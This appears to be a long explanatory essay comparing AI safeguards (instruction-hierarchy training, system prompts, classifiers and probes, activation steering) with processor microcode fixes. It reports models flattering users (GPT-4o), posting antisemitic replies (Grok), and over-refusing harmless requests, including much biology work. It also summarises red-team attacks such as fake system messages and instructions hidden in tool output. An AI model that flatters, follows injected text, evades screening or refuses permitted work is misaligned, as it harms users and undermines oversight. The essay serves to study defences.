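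Training can also teach a model to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests worded to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these out, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Other researchers have varied the method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the system's and user's instructions relate. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the exact response it calls for. The model then learns from the pair which response to prefer.

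All of these methods change the weights, so a system prompt is like a disable bit in that it works well only if the designers prepared the model for it. In early 2025, *IHEval* tested whether a prompt alone could make models prioritise the system message. Adding a paragraph that told them to put it above everything else brought no noticeable improvement.

### How reliably models follow the ranking

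In early 2025, models were poor at prioritising conflicting instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave them pairs of simple conflicting instructions, and most followed the higher-priority one in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o did so in 40.8% of cases, less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The training by Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the original and retrained models, usually with a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and type of task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). The retrained model was slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its answers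 beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%. It also did no better when the system and developer messages conflicted.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations in July 2026. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. Models usually stayed within permitted topics and opinions (93.8%), but they obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

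Conflicts with text from tools were harder. When a web page or email contained an instruction the user hadn't given, the models resisted it 69.6% of the time on average. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but only 61.2% against tools. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction hidden in tool output.

McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the system prompt. The plain version stated only the rule. The firm version added clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The scripted version also specified how the model should refuse.

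| Model | Plain rule | Firm rule | Firm rule with scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

A response that kept the rule but refused in the wrong words also failed, so the lower scores in the last column don't necessarily mean that models broke the rule more often. The gain from firm wording seems to contradict *IHEval*, which found almost none. The results may differ because *IHEval* added a general statement about priorities, whereas the firm prompts reinforced a particular rule. Developers had also had more than a year to train newer models to respond to such wording.

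### Compared with a match register

A match register diverts execution every time the processor reaches the address stored in it. The circuit only compares two numbers, so the result doesn't depend on which program is running, and the faulty microcode has no part in the comparison. A system prompt has no independent trigger, because the model it is meant to correct has to interpret it using the same weights that produced the unwanted behaviour.

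Users can therefore try to get a model to ignore its instructions. One attack that Guo and colleagues tested puts a fake system message inside the user's text. A processor checks a signature before accepting new microcode, but a model can only rely on its training to recognise the fake. Guo and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Wu and others to add a learned vector to each token, showing whose message it belongs to. The vector should be harder to forge because users control only the text they type, but the model still has to learn what the vector implies.

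Even a low failure rate gives a determined attacker a chance, because they can keep trying. About one attempt in 250 succeeded against the retrained GPT-5-Mini, and the success rate gradually climbed when the researchers trained an attacker model specifically against it. They could reduce these successes by adding a classifier, a second model that checks the responses.

A system prompt can change much more than a microcode patch can, because it can address any behaviour that words can describe and can run to thousands of words. Its effects are also harder to confine. A sentence about tone can affect answers on every subject, whereas a patch for `rdrand` does not affect division.

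### GPT-4o: a new prompt, then an old model

In April 2025, OpenAI used a system prompt as an emergency patch for ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. An update to the GPT-4o model had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

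OpenAI traced the fault to training. Among other changes, the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

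OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started returning ChatGPT to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

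Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, gave a slightly different explanation at the time. McLaughlin said the company had launched the model with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the company had since "found an antidote" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, obtained copies of both prompts extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during the conversation, which may well have made the flattery worse. But OpenAI replaced the model the day after changing the prompt, which suggests that new wording alone was not enough.

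A chip vendor has no equivalent of Monday's replacement of the weights. When AMD corrected the Phenom's circuits, only people who bought a new chip benefited. OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could replace the weights for every ChatGPT user within a day, without anyone installing anything. This also took the retrained weights that caused the problem out of use. With a prompt alone, OpenAI would have kept serving a model inclined to flatter and relied on text to restrain it.

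Rolling back the faulty update presumably also removed its changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Owners of Intel processors faced a similar choice in January 2018, when the older microcode was stable but had no defence against Spectre v2. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also improve its training methods and system prompts to steer later models away from sycophancy.

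### When better weights don't exist yet

OpenAI could act quickly because it already had a suitable older model. Training a corrected model takes much longer, and a prompt can serve as a temporary fix until it is ready. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case from 2026. Some of its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures far too often, and OpenAI found that a reward signal in training favoured such words. It removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

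OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins when they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction against this to the developer prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the published text also rules out gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI gave users a command that starts Codex without the instruction, much as Intel let administrators opt out of its Downfall fix.

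Chip makers likewise work around a flaw in the current stepping and correct it in the next, but OpenAI could later give existing Codex users a model without the flaw.

### Grok: a fault in the instructions

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a change to code upstream of the chatbot had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions".

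According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, these instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The instructions also told it not to avoid politically incorrect statements. xAI temporarily took Grok offline, removed the instructions, reorganised the code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

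A patch layer can introduce a fault of its own, as Intel's 2018 microcode did when it made computers restart. Removing the instructions from Grok's system prompt was quick and needed no training, but they probably weren't the only cause of its behaviour. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and how readily a model goes along with users depends on its training as well as its prompt.

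xAI also had more than one prompt to maintain. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the company removed the permission for politically incorrect statements from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, while the prompt for the newer Grok 4 still allowed them if they were well supported. Grok 4 had another odd habit, which was to look up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. Nothing in its prompt told it to do this. Willison thought the likeliest explanation was that the model had information linking it to xAI and xAI to Musk. Publishing a system prompt helps outsiders check one layer, but it can't account for behaviour that comes from the weights.

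### Election answers and the developer interface

Companies often offer the same model through their own app and through an application programming interface (API), which other developers use to build products. The weights can be identical in the app and the API while the layers around them differ. For example, Anthropic says that updates to the system prompt in Claude's apps don't apply to its API.

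In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic says that it trains Claude to treat political views even-handedly and reinforces this through the system prompt on Claude.ai. The site also shows a banner that directs American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Developers who use the API get the trained behaviour, which is in the weights, but not the site's system prompt or banner.

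In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of chatbots' answers about elections. According to NPR, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in tests run through its developer interface, and the testers replied that the web version had given similar results.

AI companies had made the same point about an earlier test. When journalists tested models' election answers through APIs in 2024, Meta and Google said their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accuracy, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later.

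But if the web results in the 2026 test really were comparable, the missing safeguards probably made little difference. A model told to be neutral or careful still needs current information, in its prompt or from a web search, to give this year's registration deadline. In Anthropic's own tests in April, two Claude models started a search for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterm elections. Those percentages don't measure how often the models then answered correctly.

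Testers would also struggle to tell which prompt was active. Software can read a processor's microcode revision from a register, but a visitor to Claude.ai has no equivalent way to check the prompt version. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the other versions, which it uses when web search is on.

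## Classifiers: screening what goes into and comes out of a model

If a user gets a model to ignore its system prompt, the operator can still block the answer with a classifier, because the classifier doesn't depend on the main model following instructions. However, classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a hosted model, so every request passes through servers where Anthropic or its cloud partners can run classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how these handle requests about hacking, biology and some kinds of AI development:

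1. The user sends a message. The classifiers check it together with everything else the model will read, such as files and web search results. An innocent question can therefore trigger a block because of text in an attached file.
2. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable generates its answer one token at a time, and the user sees the words as they appear.
3. Checks continue during the answer. If it becomes harmful, the classifiers stop it partway.
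4. After most blocks, the Claude app sends the request to a less capable model, which has safeguards of its own. Hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology or AI development go to Opus 5. A notice tells the user about the switch.

Some blocks have no fallback, including those on attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Users can also turn the fallback off, and a block then pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

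When a classifier flags a harmless question, handing it over to a weaker model still gets the user an answer. A false alarm then does less damage than it would if the question were refused, which presumably lets Anthropic make its classifiers stricter.

### Separate models and probes

One kind of classifier is a second language model that reads the conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Running a second model on everything is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first.

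A probe is a much smaller detector that reads the main model's internal values. The server has already computed these values to produce the answer, so the probe adds very little work. The simplest kind multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of internal values, *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives 95%.

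Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the computation needed to screen Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model it was made for, because another model's internal values have different meanings. A separate classifier reads ordinary text, so it can screen several models.

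### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, one to check inputs and one to check outputs. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

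A model without safety training then generated requests on each topic and answers to them. The researchers translated and rephrased these examples to produce more, and had a model generate attempts to get around the safeguards. They also added harmless requests collected from contractors, so the classifiers would learn what to allow.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, so after each token it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. Later in training, the researchers increasingly scored the classifier on its highest estimate so far, because in real use a single high estimate stops the answer.

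Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways:

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active testers, for an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 automated attempts, using techniques left out of the training data |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Over 95% blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |
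| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

The human testers could earn up to $15,000 for a report, so they had good reason to try hard. But the prototype they attacked refused almost half of all ordinary requests, which made it impossible to sell as a product. The improved version was usable and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but it faced only automated attacks. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one system could withstand skilled people without refusing too many ordinary requests.

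### A cheaper system in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came closer to showing this. They replaced the separate input and output checks with one classifier that evaluates each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. This "exchange classifier" cost about 50% more to run than the previous system. They then put a cheaper check in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations would reach the larger classifier.

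In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first check is a probe. If its score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the conversation and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

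The probe was difficult to train because each label applied to a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. A probe trained in the usual way would learn to flag ordinary openings. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger it.

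For each system, the researchers counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attack strategies that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
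| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and fairly certain. If the previous generation increased its model's compute by about as much as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%. The gain in security is harder to judge. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the previous generation's rate, so the difference could be partly luck.

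The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but by their own measurements the previous generation had already reached 0.073%. The 0.05% includes every refusal, so some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

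### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that were designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes checked only the input. These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and many ordinary programming questions resemble both.

The training data included everyday requests with personal details removed, attack requests labelled by security experts, and harmless questions that resembled attacks, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. The researchers deliberately tested the probes on material that differed from the training data. Some test prompts were around 900,000 tokens long, mostly computer code, although the researchers had trained the main probes only on short prompts.

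The simplest probe failed on these long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text. A harmful request of a few dozen words barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens, and this probe missed 99% of the attacks. The researchers' preferred design, which takes averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

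The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |

On the hardest test, which used disguised requests, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Consulting Gemini only when the probe was unsure, about 8% of the time, seemed to produce fewer errors than using either alone, though the uncertainty is large. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues add that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

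When they chose the probe's threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense because almost all requests are harmless.

### How many harmless requests a small error rate blocks

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, then each day it makes

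100 × 0.95 = 95 correct blocks and

9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000 wrong ones.

For every harmful request the service blocks, it also blocks about 53 harmless ones. If its false-positive rate were 0.7%, the same as Google's probe on coding requests, it would wrongly block about 70,000 requests a day.

The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, the same classifier would correctly block 950 requests and still wrongly block about 5,000, so 16% of its blocks would be correct. An operator can't easily measure the share of requests that are harmful, because it would have to count the ones its classifiers miss.

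Classifiers also wrongly block mostly people whose work resembles the forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable block so many biology questions that the company doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

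On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations.

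When an approved security company and an ordinary subscriber send the same question to the same weights, the company therefore gets the model's answer, while the subscriber may get one from an Opus model. The classifiers restrict who can use the ability without removing it from the weights.

Anthropic set these safeguards to block more than it considers dangerous. In a post about the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing. It generally intends to allow lower-risk work and clearly harmless tasks such as debugging, but the classifiers block some of these as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

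Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate may be far higher than the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues measured, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable's classifiers cover much more than weapons. Anthropic later updated the biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*.

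### Models that anyone can download

All of this works only if requests pass through the operator's classifiers. A person who downloads a model's weights chooses the software that runs them. Separate classifiers and probes are additional programs, and the model still answers if the person doesn't run them. Forkast, reporting on Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, noted that people can also run copies on isolated computers, beyond any central monitoring.

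A computer's owner can also turn off processor protections, but this mainly puts their own data at risk. Someone who runs a downloaded model without the classifier may be the person the classifier was meant to stop. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has warned that the growing hacking abilities of downloadable models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

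Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to reduce the model's own ability to exploit software flaws. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the ability had grown with this training, although nobody had set out to teach the model hacking. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises in a later stage. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

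It then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

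The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Kimi K3, the older model, was already capable. In a separate test of exploit writing, the US government's NIST found it stronger than the most cyber-capable open model as of June 2026.

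Moonshot said it aimed to keep a downloadable model from extending what attackers could already do, a more limited goal than making the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for instance when they check old code. These points are reasonable but depend on Moonshot's internal comparison.

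Every downloaded copy of Moonshot's model lacks the ability that Moonshot removed. Nobody can restore it just by not running a screening program, though someone with suitable data and enough computing power could presumably train it back in. The drawback is that everyone loses the ability. Anthropic can give a hospital's security team access to Mythos while keeping Fable's safeguards for the public, but Moonshot can't give different levels of access to people who download its weights.

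### Compared with page-table isolation

Like a classifier, kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), the operating system's defence against Meltdown, adds work each time a boundary is crossed. Linux switches page tables on every system call, whether or not the program is malicious, and an operator has to screen every request, though most are harmless. Engineers have reduced this overhead with tagged address translations for KPTI and probes for classifiers.

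KPTI doesn't need to recognise an attack, because it puts nearly all of the kernel's memory out of reach. A classifier leaves the model able to give harmful answers, so it has to recognise each harmful request, including kinds its developers never thought of. KPTI also slows harmless programs slightly but doesn't change their results, whereas a chemist whose legitimate question sets off a classifier by mistake gets no answer or a weaker one.

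Anthropic's handover is a little closer to KPTI, because it moves the request to a model with weaker dangerous capabilities. But the handover happens only after a classifier flags the request. If the classifier misses it, Fable answers with its full ability.

### Several imperfect layers

The case for classifiers depends on combining them with other safeguards. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of their testers' prompts with different layers in place. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

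Partial protection can also be more effective than it seems if an attacker needs many correct answers. Suppose a dangerous process has ten independent steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation as an illustration, not an estimate. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who already knows half of them needs answers only for the other half.

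Classifiers also let companies act quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version less than three months later. Access controls and later monitoring can catch some of what the classifiers miss.

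However, testers have got at least some harmful information past every version of Anthropic's classifiers described here. Layers multiply each other's protection only if they fail independently, and an attacker can look for a single request that gets past all of them. A system can also fail to enforce a classifier's correct decision. During the 2025 test, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

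The ability stays in the weights, so a thief who copied them would get it without the surrounding checks. A chip maker can remove a circuit flaw in the next stepping without taking away anything customers want. Developers have less reason to remove knowledge of biology or software flaws from their next model, because doctors and security teams want it. Classifiers will therefore probably need to cover more as models improve.

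## Steering: changing a model's internal values while it runs

A system prompt changes a model's input, and a classifier can block the model's output before it reaches the user. Activation steering acts between the two by adding a vector to the numbers passed from one layer to the next.

### Finding a direction

A layer's list of numbers for one token is called the hidden state, *h*, and can have 4,096 entries in a Llama 2 model. To steer a model towards refusing requests, researchers first collect examples of refusing and of complying. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combined 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", with 100 pairs of opening words. Each pair has one opening for a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and one for a willing answer ("Sure! Let me"). Both openings follow the same instruction, so the instruction's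 subject should cancel out when the two examples are compared.

The simplest method is to average the hidden states in each group and subtract:

*v* = (average *h* for refusals) − (average *h* for willing answers).

Lee and colleagues used a slightly more elaborate statistical method for the same purpose. The operator then chooses a layer and adds the vector to every hidden state there:

*h'* = *h* + *a*·*v*,

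where *a* is the strength. Researchers usually scale *v* to length 1 first, so that *a* alone sets the size of the push.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The refusals average (4, 5) and the willing answers average (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state's score in this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The average willing answer scores 1.4 and the average refusal scores 6.4. A new request produces *h* = (2, 1), which scores 2, so the model would probably comply.

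| Strength *a* | New hidden state | Score along *v* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| 20 | (14, 17) | 22 |

A strength of 1 leaves the state closer to the willing answers than to the refusals, so it may have no visible effect. A strength of 5 puts it among the refusals. A strength of 20 takes it more than three times as far as a typical refusal, to values that the later layers never received in training, and the output may turn into nonsense. Even a strength of 5 raises the second number from 1 to 5, so if later layers also use that number to set the length of an answer, the length will change too.

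### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with more familiar ways of changing a model, using two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method was tested on whether it could make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. The tests covered 500 concepts at each of two layers per model, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

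Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that describes the bridge well but ignores the question scores 0.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
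| A prompt written for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (training a small change to the internal values) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, on the 2B model only | 0.676 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector found by training) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits hidden states into many separate directions, which other software then labels. Wu and colleagues concede that poor labels partly caused its low score on *AxBench*. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies directly to *AxBench* and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that even single neurons could steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods.

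A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at making a model produce it. At steering, the difference of averages scored barely a quarter as much as a prompt, but no method was significantly better at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Given one text with the concept and one without, it ranked the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. Each increase in strength made the answers follow the user's request less well. In the earlier layers, steering too strongly also weakened the concept itself.

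The comparison used ordinary requests, and nobody tried to talk the model out of its instructions. This favours prompts, because a user cannot cancel a steering vector by typing. But prompts worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while steering with the difference of averages hardly improved, so the gap may be wider on today's models.

### Steering only some requests

A refusal vector that acts on every request makes the model useless. When Lee and colleagues added one to a small Qwen model and asked it to name two countries that use the euro, it refused. They therefore used a second vector, *c*, to detect the kind of request that should trigger the first:

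*h'* = *h* + *f*·*a*·*v*.

Here *f* is 1 if the hidden state *h* passes a test and 0 if it doesn't. To pass, the cosine of the angle between *h* and the part of *h* that lies along *c* must be above a threshold, say 0.5. If *c* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), that part is (3, 0) and the cosine is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, so the steering switches on. If *h* is (1, 4), the cosine is about 0.24 and the steering stays off. Once a hidden state has passed the test, the vector acts on every later token.

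Lee and colleagues built *c* from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones. They then used a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether steering would start above or below it. On Hermes 2 Pro, steering started when the value at layer 7 fell below 0.048. They tested the result on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that the search had not used.

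| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |

Llama 2 Chat 13B, whose developers had trained it for safety, refused 88.4% of harmful requests and 3.0% of harmless ones, so steering nearly matched it without retraining. However, the test prompts came from the same 45 categories as the examples and were not designed to defeat this defence. Refusing an extra 1.4% of harmless requests would also be a lot for a busy service, and is far more than Anthropic's classifiers refuse.

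Operators can combine several conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. For this kind of restriction, conditional steering worked better than a prompt in most categories, which suggests that the best method depends on the task.

Conditional steering resembles a match register, because both intervene when a condition is met at a chosen internal point. A match register checks whether two microcode addresses are equal, but conditional steering uses a threshold, and rewording a request can move it just across. A microcode patch also skips the faulty steps, while steering lets the model's computation run and changes the values it produces.

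**Activation capping** is a gentler conditional method. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as a lawyer or a ghost. They subtracted the average hidden state for these roles from the average when the models behaved normally as assistants. The resulting direction measures how far a model has drifted from its usual character. Conversations about the model's own consciousness, or with emotionally vulnerable users, often caused this drift.

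Capping sets a minimum, τ, for the score along this direction:

*h'* = *h* − *v*·min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0).

In the two-number example, *h* = (2, 1) scores 2. If τ is 4, the formula adds 2*v* and gives (3.2, 2.6), which scores exactly 4. A state that already scores 6 stays as it is.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on a sample of 1,100 prompts that used role-play to get past the models' safety training. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the benefit. They also replayed a simulated conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B had encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

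The minimum must be set carefully, however. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

### Persona vectors, at run time and in training

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) applied the difference of averages to character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract such a vector using only a plain-language description of the trait. Operators can then monitor the trait by measuring hidden states along the vector, or suppress it by steering with a negative strength.

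*Persona Vectors* also proposed using the vector during training. In preventative steering, developers use the vector to push the model *towards* the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then remove the vector before release. Because the vector supplies the trait, training doesn't need to produce it. Suppose matching the training examples requires a sycophancy score of 5 and the model scores 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the missing 4. If a vector already supplies it, training needs to change the weights much less, and the score should fall back towards 1 when the vector is removed.

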